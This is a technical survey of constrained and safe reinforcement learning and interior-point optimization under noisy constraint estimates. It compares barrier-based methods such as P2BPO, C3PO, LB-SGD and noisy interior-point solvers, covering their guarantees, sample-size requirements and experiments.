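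This is good evidence that the extension handles infeasible starts and competing constraints, but those experiments had no sampling noise in the constraints. The straight line begins at a slack of 0.0025 when t = 20. The correct weight at the running example's true slack of 2 is 0.025, but in the 24% of batches with a false alarm the weight is 800 times too large, at 20.

An operator could start the line at a larger slack, such as one standard error, but the cap is η divided by that slack. If the line starts at 2.83 and the required weight is 1, η must exceed 2.83. Noise therefore sets a minimum barrier weight, and so a minimum loss of reward.

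*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* applies a log barrier with a linear extension to a cost critic's predictions, in an algorithm that reuses old data. It reports stable gradients and quick recovery. But critic bias matters as much as batch noise here, because if the critic underestimates cost, the penalty stays on its gentle logarithmic part when the policy is already over the limit.

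A curved extension can make the weight rise with the violation. The relaxed barrier in *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (2021) replaces the logarithm below a small slack δ with a smooth function whose curvature is no greater than at the join. A quadratic is the simplest choice. If it matches the logarithm's value, slope and curvature at δ, the weight below δ is

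η(2δ − ŝ)/δ².

The quadratic piece eventually outweighs any bounded reward gradient, so unlike a linear piece, it does not need a cap set above the required weight. Because its weight is linear in ŝ, errors in the slack average out as long as the estimates stay below δ, but the factor 1/δ² still multiplies them. With δ = 0.5, the standard error of 2.83 in the slack becomes 11.3η in the weight. With δ = 2.83, it becomes only 0.35η, but the quadratic then begins well inside the feasible set.

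### A permeable barrier

P2BPO, the method of Dey and colleagues, replaces the logarithm with the softplus function

(1/β) ln(1 + e^(βv)),

where v is the predicted violation, which is negative inside the feasible set. The weight on the cost gradient is 1/(1 + e^(−βv)). It is close to zero deep inside the set, one half on the limit and close to one far outside. "Permeable" refers to the small part of the penalty that extends into the feasible set. A smaller β spreads it further.

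The table gives the weight for three estimates of the slack, using η = 2, a join at a slack of 1 for the extended barriers, and β = 1 for the softplus. Here v is minus the estimated slack.

| Barrier | Slack 2 | Slack 0.2 | Slack −2 | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 1 | 10 | undefined | none |
| Clipped, or linear extension | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quadratic extension | 1 | 3.6 | 8 | none |
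| Softplus | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 1 |

The softplus reacts least to noise, but it is also the weakest barrier. Dey and colleagues claim that the optimal value of their objective differs from that of the constrained problem by at most m ln(2)/β, but their proof supports only one direction of this bound. Inside the feasible set, the softplus is at most ln(2)/β, so the penalty cannot make the optimum much worse. The proof does not rule out a penalized optimum that is much better than the constrained one because it violates the constraint. If the reward in the toy problem rose twice as fast as the cost, a weight of at most 1 on the cost could never stop x from increasing.

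The paper defines a multiplier that grows with violations and would solve this problem, but the final objective leaves it out. The scale of the costs also matters. In the paper's formula, v includes the current violation multiplied by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and β = 10, a slack of 2 gives a weight of 0.45 and a violation of 2 gives 0.55, so the penalty hardly differs between them. Without the 1 − γ factor, the weight at a slack of 2 would be about two in a billion, and the barrier would behave almost like a switch.

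Dey and colleagues trained P2BPO on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds, then ran each trained policy for 128 episodes. P2BPO's mean cost was at or below the limit on seven tasks and 27 on the eighth. IPO exceeded the limit on seven of the eight, with a mean cost of 143 on the worst. On the one task where they varied β, the cost oscillated with β = 1, fluctuated close to the limit with β = 100, and was steadier with β = 10.

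P2BPO did much worse in a later test by Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025, *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*), exceeding the same limit on five of eight tasks. On a task where a simulated car presses buttons, its mean cost was 125, compared with the 24 Dey and colleagues had reported on their version. Milosevic and colleagues suggest that the missing penalty multiplier may be the reason.

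### The preemptive penalty

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the linear extension of Kervadec and colleagues with a trust region. "Preemptive" means that the penalty acts before a violation, which is true of any log barrier. The algorithm rescales each step to a fixed length set by the size of the trust region, so an extreme weight cannot make the step longer. A tenfold error in the weight can still turn the update towards pure cost reduction. The step also does not get shorter near the limit, so one bad estimate can carry the policy across it.

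The method also pays a bonus reward near the limit for actions with a large effect on cost. For each action, the bonus depends on

|A꜀|/((1 − γ) max(|ŝ|, ε)),

and a gate switches it off when the slack is far from zero. Yang and colleagues describe the bonus as encouraging behaviour that stays feasible. But the formula takes the absolute value of the cost advantage, so an action that raises the cost earns as much as one that lowers it by the same amount. It also divides by the estimated slack a second time, although a softmax keeps the result between 0 and 1.

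In their theorem, the gap is at most m/τ plus a term for the largest possible bonus, where τ corresponds to t. They also state that, from any starting policy, the method's cumulative violation is lower than that of Lagrangian methods by an amount that grows without bound. This cannot be true in general if violations are counted as zero or more, because a Lagrangian method may never violate a loose enough limit, leaving no violation to reduce.

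The experiments are more persuasive. Yang and colleagues used four tasks in which simulated robots walk or run under a speed limit. They set each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent and used six random seeds. Their method finished within the cost limit on all four tasks, and IPO did so on one.

| Task | Cost limit | IPO: reward | IPO: cost | Preemptive penalty: reward | Preemptive penalty: cost |
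|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,096 | 247 | 1,342 | 239 |
| Walker | 333 | 3,138 | 344 | 3,572 | 313 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,966 | 505 | 3,752 | 449 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,835 | 476 | 3,747 | 432 |

IPO got a higher reward on the last two tasks, but only by exceeding the limit. The new method's costs were 3% to 6% below the limits. These are averages at the end of training, so some earlier policies may have been infeasible.

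### A penalty that moves with the policy

C3PO, the method in the paper by Milosevic and colleagues, avoids dividing by the slack altogether. Let ΔC be the increase in cost that the algorithm predicts from moving to a new policy. The penalty is

κ max(0, ΔC − min(ŝ, wŝ)),

with w between 0 and 1. When the estimated slack is positive, an update can use up a fraction w of it without penalty. Milosevic and colleagues set w to 0.05 and κ to 30. With exact estimates, a policy that starts at a slack of 20 and uses its full allowance every time reaches a slack of 2 after about 45 updates, and gets ever closer to the limit without touching it. The name refers to the central path, the sequence of solutions that a barrier method passes through as its weight shrinks.

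If κ is at least as large as the constraint's multiplier, the penalized update has the same solution as one with a strict limit on ΔC. Milosevic and colleagues prove this for the convex version of the update, assuming exact quantities. C3PO therefore avoids the permanent reward loss of η that a fixed log barrier causes.

Noise in the slack also has a milder effect. Estimating 0.2 instead of 2 reduces the allowance from 0.1 to 0.01, which only makes the update more cautious. False alarms matter more, because a negative estimate requires the predicted cost to fall by the whole apparent violation. In the running example, a policy with a true slack of 2 must lower its cost by about 0.28 on average over the noise, whereas its cost could rise by 0.1 if the slack were known exactly. The average allowance reaches zero at a true slack of about 3.3, so here too the noise creates a safety margin that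 the operator did not choose.

C3PO uses a finite penalty, so policies can cross the cost limit. Milosevic and colleagues present this as a way to allow unsafe policies during training, mainly when only the final policy has to be safe. They tested C3PO on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, five random seeds and 10 million steps per run. The policies were feasible for most of training. At the end, the mean cost was between 1.2 and 20.2 on six tasks, but 37.9 on a navigation task and 53.4 on the task with the car and buttons.

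The C3PO paper concludes that C3PO consistently earns more than earlier PPO-style penalty methods while keeping more strictly to the cost limit, but its results are more mixed. With w = 1 the formula becomes that of P3O, an earlier method that also finished over the limit on two of the eight tasks. C3PO earned far more than P3O on several navigation tasks. On one of them its reward was 23.8 against P3O's 5.7, but its cost was over the limit and P3O's was not. On the four locomotion tasks C3PO had lower costs than P3O, but on three of them it also earned less.

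## Setting log-barrier step and batch sizes so that every iterate stays feasible

LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent), the method of Usmanova and colleagues, keeps the true logarithm instead of making the penalty finite, and restricts the length of each step. From each batch the algorithm computes a lower bound on the slack, and it never takes a step that could use up more than half of that bound. If the operator supplies correct constants, every iterate is feasible with high probability, however noisy the barrier gradient is. But the same rule can shorten the steps so much that the method makes no progress, and preventing that requires very large batches.

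### The inputs and the update

LB-SGD starts from a point that the operator knows to be safe, with a slack of at least some β > 0. The feasible set must be bounded. The reward and the costs must be Lipschitz (they change by at most L per unit of distance) and smooth (their gradients change by at most M per unit of distance). The operator must know upper bounds on L and M, and a σ such that, for every δ, the error of a single cost sample exceeds σ√(ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. The cost samples must be unbiased. The gradient samples must satisfy a similar noise bound, but they may be biased if the operator knows how large the bias can be.

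The last assumption is a constraint qualification, a condition on the shape of the feasible set near its boundary. At every point where one or more constraints have slack below some small ρ, there must be a single direction in which all of those costs fall at a rate of at least l. A narrow corridor between two constraints can violate this, because moving away from one wall means moving towards the other. With only one constraint, the gradient of the cost must still be longer than l everywhere near the limit, so a cost function with a flat spot there fails the condition. Usmanova and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they write that a problem with one constraint satisfies it by definition.

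Each update has four steps:

1. The algorithm takes n samples at the current point and averages them to get the estimated slack ŝ and estimated gradients of the reward and the cost.
2. It forms the barrier gradient g, which is the reward gradient minus η/ŝ times the cost gradient, with one such term for each constraint.
3. It computes a lower bound on the slack, a = ŝ − σ√(ln(1/δ)/n), and an upper bound q on how steeply the cost changes in the direction of g.
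4. It moves in the direction of g by a distance of at most a/(2q + √(aM)), using the smallest such value if there are several constraints.

A further cap, on the step size rather than the distance, serves convergence and has no role in the safety proof.

### Why a step uses at most half the slack

Suppose first that the algorithm knows the true slack s and the true steepness q. Over a distance r, a smooth cost can rise by at most qr + Mr²/2. The first term comes from the slope and the second from the curvature. Let

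w = √(sM)/(2q + √(sM)),

which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the denominator is due to curvature. If r is the full permitted distance, s/(2q + √(sM)), the slope term equals s(1 − w)/2 and the curvature term equals sw²/2. The cost therefore rises by at most

(s/2)(1 − w + w²).

Since w² is never larger than w, this is at most s/2.

With sampled data, the algorithm replaces the slack s with its lower bound a, and the true steepness with an upper bound. Both substitutions shorten the step. As long as both bounds hold, the constraint value rises by at most a/2, so the new slack is at least half the old one. Starting from a slack of 20, the next three iterates have slacks of at least 10, 5 and 2.5. The slack can become very small, but it cannot reach zero in a finite number of updates.

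The argument works for any g. If a noisy slack estimate makes the barrier term ten times too large, the step may go in a poor direction, but its length stays within the bound. The logarithm is also defined at every step, because the algorithm moves only when a is positive, and ŝ is always larger than a.

Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019) used a simpler rule in the earlier *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization*, limiting each step to a length of a/(2L). A constraint value that rises by at most L per unit of distance can then rise by at most a/2 in one step. They credit Hinder and Ye, who assumed exact gradients, with the idea of adapting the step to the slack.

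The newer rule helps mainly away from the boundary of the feasible set. Suppose the constraint is x² ≤ 25, so x can range from −5 to 5. Then L is 10 and M is 2. At x = 1 the slack is 24, and the older rule allows a distance of 1.2 while the newer rule allows 2.2. At x = 4.9 both allow about 0.05.

### From one step to the whole run

Each update relies on 2m + 1 bounds, where m is the number of constraints: one on each cost, one on each cost gradient and one on the reward gradient. If each may fail with probability δ, the union bound gives a total failure probability of at most (2m + 1)Tδ over T updates. To keep the whole path feasible with probability at least 1 − δ̂, the operator therefore sets

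δ = δ̂/((2m + 1)T).

For one constraint, 1,000 updates and a total failure probability of 1%, δ is about 3.3 in a million. If δ were 0.001 instead, the bound on the total failure probability would reach 3% after ten updates and pass 100% after 334, at which point it would no longer guarantee anything.

The proof is somewhat conservative about failed bounds, because a step that uses a/2 stays feasible as long as the true slack exceeds a/2, even if it is less than a.

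### When the lower bound reaches zero

If a is zero or negative, no step is provably safe and the algorithm stops. In the running example, where the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, the lower bound for a batch of 50 episodes with δ = 0.001 is 7.4 below the estimate. At a true slack of 2, fewer than 3% of batches would allow a step, so the run would be safe but useless.

After stopping, the operator can run more episodes with the current policy, which is feasible if the earlier bounds held, and then try again, as long as the extra check gets its own share of δ̂. At a slack of 2, about 690 episodes are enough to make the lower bound positive in a typical batch.

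A positive lower bound allows the algorithm to move, but useful movement also needs a reasonably accurate barrier gradient. The proof of convergence lets the total error of g be at most η/4 and divides that allowance equally among 3m + 2 sources of error. Noise in the cost estimate contributes about ηLσ√(ln(1/δ)/n)/a². The barrier weight η cancels, which leaves the condition

σ/√n ≤ a²/(4(3m + 2)L√(ln(1/δ))).

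The permitted standard error is proportional to the square of a, the lower bound on the slack, so the batch size grows as 1/a⁴. With σ = 20, one constraint, L = 1 and δ = 0.001, a lower bound of 2 requires a standard error of at most 0.076, or about 69,000 samples per update. A lower bound of 1 requires about 1.1 million samples.

So at a slack of 2, the method needs about a hundred times as many episodes to make progress as it needs to be allowed to move. If an episode has 1,000 steps, a single update uses 69 million steps, almost seven times as many as an entire training run in the experiments with MICE or C3PO.

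These figures are low for two reasons. First, they cover only the noise in the cost. The gradients have their own conditions, which can be stricter if the gradient samples are very noisy. Second, they treat σ as the standard deviation, but for normally distributed errors the noise assumption holds at every δ only if σ is √2 times the standard deviation, which doubles both counts. If σ is set to the standard deviation and δ = 0.001, the lower bound on the slack would fail in about 0.4% of batches, four times the stated rate.

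With δ at 3.3 in a million, to cover 1,000 updates, the count at a slack of 2 rises from 69,000 to about 126,000.

### Keeping a distance from the limit

The cap on the step size is 1/K, where

K = M₀ + 10η Σ Mᵢ/aᵢ + 8η Σ qᵢ²/aᵢ².

Here M₀ is the smoothness constant of the reward, and the sums run over the constraints. K is an upper bound on the curvature of the barrier objective within the region the half-slack rule allows. This bound ensures that a step along an accurate gradient improves the objective and does not overshoot the optimum.

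In the toy problem, where reward and cost both equal x, the half-slack rule limits the early steps and the curvature cap limits the later ones. With a cost limit of 25, η = 1 and exact estimates, a run that starts with a slack of 20 halves it to 10, 5 and then 2.5. Under the curvature cap, the slack then falls to 2.03, 1.77 and so on towards 1, where the barrier objective has its maximum.

With noise, the proof of convergence also has to show that the slack does not dwindle over the run. Usmanova and colleagues prove that if the batches are large enough, the lower bound a stays above cη with high probability, where

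c = ½ (l/(4L(2m + 1)))ᵐ.

Near a constraint boundary, the barrier term dominates the gradient and pushes the iterate back. The constraint qualification is needed because the pushes from several constraints could otherwise cancel.

Even in the best case, l = L, the constant is only 1/24 with one constraint and 1/800 with two. The basic algorithm uses the same batch size throughout, so the theorem, read strictly, requires a batch large enough for the smallest slack the proof allows. With one constraint and η = 2, that slack is 1/12, and the noise condition then requires about 23 billion samples per update. Choosing each batch size according to the slack left by the previous update makes more sense, since most iterates will have much more slack than the worst case.

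### The total number of samples

The number of samples needed for a whole run depends on the type of problem. The table gives the order of magnitude needed to reach accuracy ε when gradient samples are available, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Updates | Samples per update | Total samples | Growth of the total when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁷ | 128 times |
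| Convex | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁶ | 64 times |
| Strongly convex | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁴ | 16 times |

The meaning of ε differs between the rows. For convex problems, the reward is within ε of the best feasible reward, but for non-convex ones, the result is only a point where the first-order optimality conditions hold to within ε, and it may be a poor local optimum. When the barrier objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the gradient error can be of order √ε instead of ε, so smaller batches are enough. Usmanova and colleagues had a total of ε⁻⁵ for this case in an earlier version, and they credit the improvement to ideas from Ni and Kamgarpour's analysis.

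For non-convex problems without constraints, any algorithm needs at least on the order of ε⁻⁴ noisy gradients in the worst case. Usmanova and colleagues attribute the extra factor of ε⁻³ in their bound to safety. However, they are comparing an upper bound for their method with constraints to a lower bound for all methods without them. The gap could reflect the difficulty of safe optimization, but it could just as well reflect the log barrier or a loose proof. They know of no lower bound for safe convex optimization with unknown constraints and only noisy values.

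When the algorithm can observe only function values, it has to estimate gradients by evaluating nearby points, which must also be safe. Usmanova and colleagues draw these points from a sphere around the current iterate, with a radius that satisfies the same half-slack rule. They reject the common choice of normally distributed perturbations because these can be arbitrarily large, so some trials would land outside the feasible set.

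### Tests against safe Bayesian optimization

Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with SafeOpt, which uses a Gaussian-process model to decide which points are safe to try, and with LineBO, which applies SafeOpt along one line at a time. On a quadratic objective inside a box, with the optimum on the boundary, LB-SGD needed noticeably fewer measurements than either method once there were four variables. A non-convex function was easier for the Gaussian-process methods, partly because it had only two constraints to model. On that function with four variables, LB-SGD still did better than SafeOpt and about as well as LineBO.

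The difference in computing time was much larger. A run on the four-variable box problem took 0.8 seconds with LB-SGD, 41 seconds with LineBO and 213 seconds with a faster variant of SafeOpt. On a third problem, with 20 variables, LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds and LineBO took 1,038 seconds. LineBO also had difficulty finding the optimum there when it lay on the boundary, because few of the lines through a point near the boundary contain points that are both safe and better. When the optimum was well inside the feasible set, LineBO was very efficient.

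These results are informative about computing time but much less so about noise. On the box problem, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, which in two dimensions is about 0.14% of the slack at the centre of the box. In the running example, at a slack of 2, the standard deviation is ten times the slack. In two dimensions, the algorithm used only one measurement per step. By the noise condition above, with δ = 0.001, that is enough only down to a slack of about 0.4, and the optimum is on the boundary, where the slack is zero. Unlike the basic algorithm, the implementation also replaces very small or negative slack estimates with a fixed positive number and reduces η during the run. The experiments therefore show that the method can work with far smaller batches than the theory requires when measurements are precise.

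### A test in reinforcement learning

For a larger test, Usmanova and colleagues built LB-SGD into LAMBDA, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment from camera images and trains a policy on simulated experience from that model. The policy had about 588,000 parameters. The tasks came from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles.

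LB-SGD needs a safe starting policy, so each of three robots was trained first on an easier task with a larger goal area and then on one with a smaller goal area, using five random seeds per robot. LB-SGD kept the constraint satisfied after the switch. With an augmented Lagrangian method, the constraint cost rose rapidly for all three robots because the multiplier had to adjust to the new task. LB-SGD's caution made its final rewards slightly lower. CPO, trained on each task separately for at least 10 million steps, violated the constraint on all of them.

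The experiment is evidence that the step rule works in practice, but the theorem does not cover it. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from a learned model are biased and may not satisfy the noise assumption. The guarantee also does not cover the first stage of training, which produced the safe policy. On a real robot, that policy would have to come from a simulator, an existing controller or human demonstrations.

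### The extension to constrained Markov decision processes

For non-convex problems, the general theory guarantees only a first-order point, and policy optimization is nearly always non-convex. But Ni and Kamgarpour use the structure of a CMDP to prove that the same algorithm's final policy has a reward close to the best of any feasible policy, and that with high probability every policy along the way is feasible.

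They keep the safe start and the constraint qualification. They show by example that without the constraint qualification, the iterates can come within a distance of order e^(−1/η) of the constraint limit, where accurate gradients would take an enormous number of samples. They also add three assumptions about the policy class.

The first is that constants G and H bound the first and second derivatives of the logarithm of an action's probability with respect to the parameters. Softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability, satisfy this, and so do Gaussian policies with clipped actions.

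Relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy, a further assumption about exploration, requires the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix to stay above some μ > 0. This matrix measures how strongly changes in the parameters affect the policy's action probabilities. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that softmax policies violate the assumption as they become deterministic. Keeping the parameters within a bounded region prevents this, but it also excludes nearly deterministic policies, one of which may be the best policy.

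The remaining assumption bounds the transfer error, which measures how well the policy class can represent the advantages of actions in the states that an optimal policy visits. The error is zero for a softmax policy with a separate parameter for every state and action, and tends to be smaller for richer policy classes.

Under these assumptions, the gap between the current reward and the best one is at most the sum of mη, a term for the transfer error, and a constant times the length of the barrier gradient divided by μ. A small gradient therefore implies a nearly optimal policy, even though the problem is not convex. This reduces the total from ε⁻⁷ to ε⁻⁶. The transfer error term does not shrink with more data.

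Even this exponent gives little idea of the actual number of samples, because the full bound contains the factor

(1 − γ)^(−10 − 12m).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and one constraint, that is 10⁴⁴. Each additional constraint multiplies it by 10²⁴. The bound describes how the number of samples required grows as ε shrinks, but it is not suitable for planning an experiment.

The exponents also don't reliably show which guarantees are harder to achieve. Ni and Kamgarpour list a method called RPG-PD whose proof requires ε⁻¹⁴ samples, even though it guarantees feasibility only for the final policy and has access to a simulator. All of these are upper bounds, and a better proof may lower them. Ni and Kamgarpour themselves raise the open question of whether safe exploration needs ε⁻⁶ samples.

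The authors tested LB-SGD in a small grid world, where it stayed feasible and reached the optimal policy with fewer samples than RPG-PD. RPG-PD and IPO, which uses the same barrier as LB-SGD but with a fixed step size, also stayed feasible, but only after their step sizes were tuned by hand. Tuning is harmless in a grid world, but on a physical system each bad setting could cause a real violation, so a rule that needs no tuning is more useful there than in the experiment.

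### Which constants an operator can know

The safety theorem holds only if the constants are correct, and some are much easier to obtain than others. A safe starting policy often exists, such as the controller already in use, and the operator can measure its slack with a large batch before training begins.

The operator can set σ from data or from a known range. With the running example's range of 0 to 200, Hoeffding's inequality increases the batch sizes by a factor of more than 50 compared with σ = 20. Using a standard deviation estimated from past episodes requires far fewer samples, but the estimate can be too low if those episodes don't include rare accidents. The operator can easily bound the bias from cutting episodes short, but usually has no valid bound on the bias of a learned cost critic.

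The smoothness constant M is the hardest input, because it describes the cost at policies that nobody has tried yet. Ni and Kamgarpour derive both constants from the policy class:

L = G/(1 − γ)² and M = (G² + H)/(1 − γ)².

An operator can calculate these constants in advance, but with γ = 0.99 and G = H = 1 they come to 10,000 and 20,000. At a slack of 2, the half-slack rule would then limit each step to a distance of 0.01 in parameter space, even in a direction where the cost is locally flat. The noise bound, σ = √2/(1 − γ), is about 141. With this bound, L = 10,000, one constraint and δ = 0.001, the noise condition would require roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ episodes per update.

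An operator will therefore have to estimate M, and the half-slack rule leaves some room for error. If the true M is κ times the value the algorithm uses, and the other bounds are correct, the cost can rise by at most (a/2)(1 − w + κw²), with w calculated from the algorithm's value. This stays within the slack for any κ up to 2. If κ is above 2, a step in a flat direction can cross the limit. Where the slope dominates, w is small and the rule tolerates much larger errors in M.

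The constant l from the constraint qualification cannot be known in practice, but neither the step formula nor the safety theorem uses it. If l is smaller than expected, the run slows or stalls, and the operator will notice. Underestimating M or σ causes no such visible symptom before a violation, so it is worth checking separately. After each update, the operator can compare the rise in estimated cost with a/2. If the rise exceeds a/2 by clearly more than the sampling error, one of the constants is wrong. This check can reveal the error while the policy still has slack.

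## Using interior-point solvers with noisy constraint values

LB-SGD keeps every iterate feasible but needs very large batches to make progress near the constraint boundary. IPOPT and KNITRO, two of the best-known general-purpose nonlinear solvers, also use a log barrier, but they apply it to an extra variable instead of the estimated slack. A bad estimate therefore cannot make the logarithm undefined, although the iterates may violate the constraint before the solver reaches a solution.

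### A separate variable for the slack

These solvers minimize by convention, so let f(x) = −R(x) and c(x) = C(x) − d. The constraint is then c(x) ≤ 0. The solver adds a variable s for each constraint and works on the barrier problem

minimize f(x) − η Σ log sᵢ, subject to c(x) + s = 0 and s > 0.

Here s is a variable that the solver stores and updates, and it equals the true slack only when c(x) + s = 0. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and a batch averages 25.5. IPO takes the logarithm of the estimated slack, −0.5, which is undefined. A solver with s = 1 takes log 1 instead. The noisy constraint value enters through the residual, c(x) + s = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which later steps are meant to reduce to zero.

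The solver can also start from an infeasible x. Curtis, Dezfulian and Wächter (2025), in *An Interior-Point Algorithm for Continuous Nonlinearly Constrained Optimization*, argue that enforcing nonlinear constraints at every iterate is typically inefficient. Because its iterates can violate these constraints, the method can't be used for learning on real equipment.

### One iteration with bounded noise

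The algorithm of Curtis and colleagues assumes that the noise stays within bounds the operator knows. At every point, the reading ĉ(x) is within ε of the true c(x), and the reading of the objective is within ε₀ of f(x). Similar bounds apply to the derivatives. The noise can be deterministic, such as numerical error in a simulator that returns the same wrong value whenever it evaluates the same point.

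Batch averages fit this assumption less well, because their errors have no small upper bound. An operator could use a high-confidence bound as ε, but it would have to cover errors in both directions at every evaluation in the run. In the running example, with 50 episodes per batch, a bound that assumes normal errors and covers 1,000 evaluations with 99% confidence is 12.5, half the cost limit.

Each iteration has six steps:

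1. A normal step moves x and s to reduce the residual, based on a linear approximation of the constraints. A trust region limits its length.
2. A tangential step lowers a quadratic approximation of the barrier objective, in directions that leave the linearized residual unchanged.
3. The algorithm adds the two steps together and, if necessary, adjusts the weight that it gives to the objective when judging progress.
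4. It shortens the combined step if any s would otherwise lose more than a fixed fraction of its value, such as 99%.
5. It halves the step until the new point passes an acceptance test.
6. It resets any s that is smaller than the noisy slack.

The rule in step 4 resembles the half-slack rule of LB-SGD, but it keeps only the stored variable positive. The true slack can still become negative in the same step.

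Without the reset, the residual would count spare slack as an error. If the noisy slack is 3 and s is 1, the residual is −2 even though the constraint appears to hold comfortably, so the algorithm raises s to 3. The reset never lowers s, as the table shows.

| Noisy slack | s before the reset | s after the reset | Residual after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
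| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the logarithm is applied to a noisy number, but only when that number is larger than an s that was already positive, so the logarithm is always defined.

### Judging progress with a noisy merit function

A step that reduces the residual may make the objective worse. To decide whether the step is an improvement overall, the algorithm combines both in a merit function,

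φ = τ(f̂(x) − η Σ log sᵢ) + ‖ĉ(x) + s‖,

where f̂(x) is the noisy objective and τ is the merit parameter. Lower values are better. If the combined step does not promise a large enough decrease, the algorithm lowers τ, which gives the residual more relative weight. It never raises τ again.

In an exact solver, the acceptance test requires φ to fall by a small fraction of the predicted decrease. With noise, this test can reject good steps. Each value of φ can be wrong by up to E = τε₀ + ε, so the difference between two values can be wrong by up to 2E. Suppose τ = 0.1 and both noise bounds are 0.01, so E = 0.011. A step that lowers the true merit value from 1.000 to 0.995 might produce readings of 0.990 and 1.005, an apparent increase. Halving the step would not help, because that shrinks the true decrease but not the noise.

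Curtis and colleagues therefore add (2 + ζ)E to the highest value that the test accepts, with ζ = 0.1 in their experiments. A short enough step then always passes, so the search for a step length always ends. The drawback is that the algorithm may accept a step that increases the true merit value. The test allows a measured increase of almost 2.1E, and noise can hide another 2E, so the true value can rise by up to about 4.1E in one step, or 0.045 in the example.

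### A guarantee for one barrier weight

The main theorem concerns a single barrier problem with a fixed weight η. To measure stationarity, Curtis and colleagues consider the step the algorithm would have computed from exact values. The measure is the decrease in the true merit function that a linear model predicts for this step. It is zero exactly when the first-order optimality conditions of the barrier problem hold, unless the iterate is an infeasible point where no small move reduces the violation. They prove that if the algorithm does not stop early, the measure falls below a threshold that depends on the noise in at least one iterate.

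This is weaker than convergence. The theorem does not guarantee that later iterates stay below the threshold, and the operator cannot observe the measure, which depends on exact values. Even as the noise goes to zero, the threshold contains a term proportional to the initial merit parameter times a bound on the objective's gradient.

The problem occurs because τ never increases, so noise in one iteration can affect all later ones. In the worst case, the noisy readings fail to lower τ enough, and the algorithm puts too little weight on the constraint. Starting with a small τ reduces this risk, but Curtis and colleagues warn that it may not perform best in practice.

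The theorem also assumes that the noise in the constraint derivatives is small compared with the derivatives themselves. Otherwise the algorithm may not identify a direction that reduces the residual. Without this assumption, the paper proves a weaker result about progress towards feasibility, which does not establish that the point is close to optimal.

### Why the weight cannot simply go to zero

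Interior-point methods usually reduce the barrier parameter η only after solving the current barrier problem accurately enough. With persistent noise, the algorithm may never reach that accuracy, so Curtis and colleagues give no guarantee for the original problem as η goes to zero.

Even with a perfect test for reducing η, the slack s can become too small to measure reliably. At the solution of the barrier problem, s equals η/λ, where λ is the constraint's multiplier. If λ is 1 and the noise bound ε is 0.01, setting η to 0.1 gives a slack ten times larger than the noise bound, but reducing η to 0.0001 gives a slack of 0.0001, which is too small to distinguish from a violation in the noisy readings.

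Curtis and colleagues suggest a heuristic for operators who still want to reduce the weight η. The solver estimates the theorem's threshold and reduces η once the predicted decrease, computed from noisy readings, falls below that estimate. The heuristic may give better solutions in practice, but the theorem does not cover it.

Tests of the fixed-weight algorithm used 137 problems from CUTE, a standard collection for testing optimization software, none with more than 100 variables or constraints. The weights were 0.1 and 0.0001. The noise bounds were 0.01 and 0.000001 for function values, and the square roots of these, 0.1 and 0.001, for derivatives. Each run lasted 2,000 iterations or one hour, and the results were averages over the last ten iterates.

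The algorithm reached points that were nearly stationary even when Curtis and colleagues evaluated them with exact values. The two barrier weights gave comparable results, so making the weight 1,000 times smaller brought no clear benefit. One would expect this if noise, rather than the barrier, limits the accuracy.

The tests favoured the algorithm by giving it the correct noise bounds. The smaller noise level is also far lower than sampled cost estimates can realistically achieve. Even if an operator rescaled the running example so that an error of 0.01 meant 1% of the cost limit, a bound covering 1,000 evaluations would require about 125,000 episodes per evaluation. The results measure stationarity and do not include how many of the final points violated the true constraints.

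### Violations within the noise bound

A final point can look feasible and still violate the constraint. If the reading satisfies ĉ(x) ≤ 0, then all that follows about the true value is

c(x) ≤ ĉ(x) + ε ≤ ε.

With a cost limit of 25 and ε = 2, a reading of 24.9 could mean a true cost of 26.9. More iterations do not help, because none of the solver's readings show the violation.

The remedy is a safety margin, as for batch averages, except that a margin of ε never fails as long as the bound is correct. If the operator accepts only points with ĉ(x) ≤ −ε, then

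c(x) ≤ ĉ(x) + ε ≤ 0.

In the example, the reading must be 23 or lower. Noise can also raise the reading, so a point with a true cost of 21.1 might have a reading of 23.1 and fail. A point is certain to pass only if its true slack is at least 2ε, or 4. If the bound is wrong and errors can reach 3 instead of 2, a point with a reading of 23 may have a true cost of 26.

The operator should apply this check to the reading, not to s, because s is positive even at infeasible points. A solver stops with a small residual r, so the reading is r − s, which is positive if r is larger than s. Even with a tightened limit, the intermediate points may still violate the original constraint.

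The barrier weight η provides some of the same protection as a tighter limit. If the solver reaches a point with zero residual and slack s = η/λ, the true violation is at most ε − η/λ. In the toy problem where reward and cost both equal x, the multiplier λ is 1, so setting η to at least ε makes such a point feasible without tightening the limit. The reward is still lower by about η, as usual.

### What exact constraints make possible

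Stronger results exist for problems where only the objective is noisy. *On the Convergence of Interior-Point Methods for Bound-Constrained Nonlinear Optimization Problems* (Dezfulian and Wächter, 2024) studies constraints of the form x ≥ 0. Because x is known exactly, the solver can compute the logarithm exactly and keep every iterate strictly feasible. It also needs no merit parameter, because the barrier objective alone measures progress.

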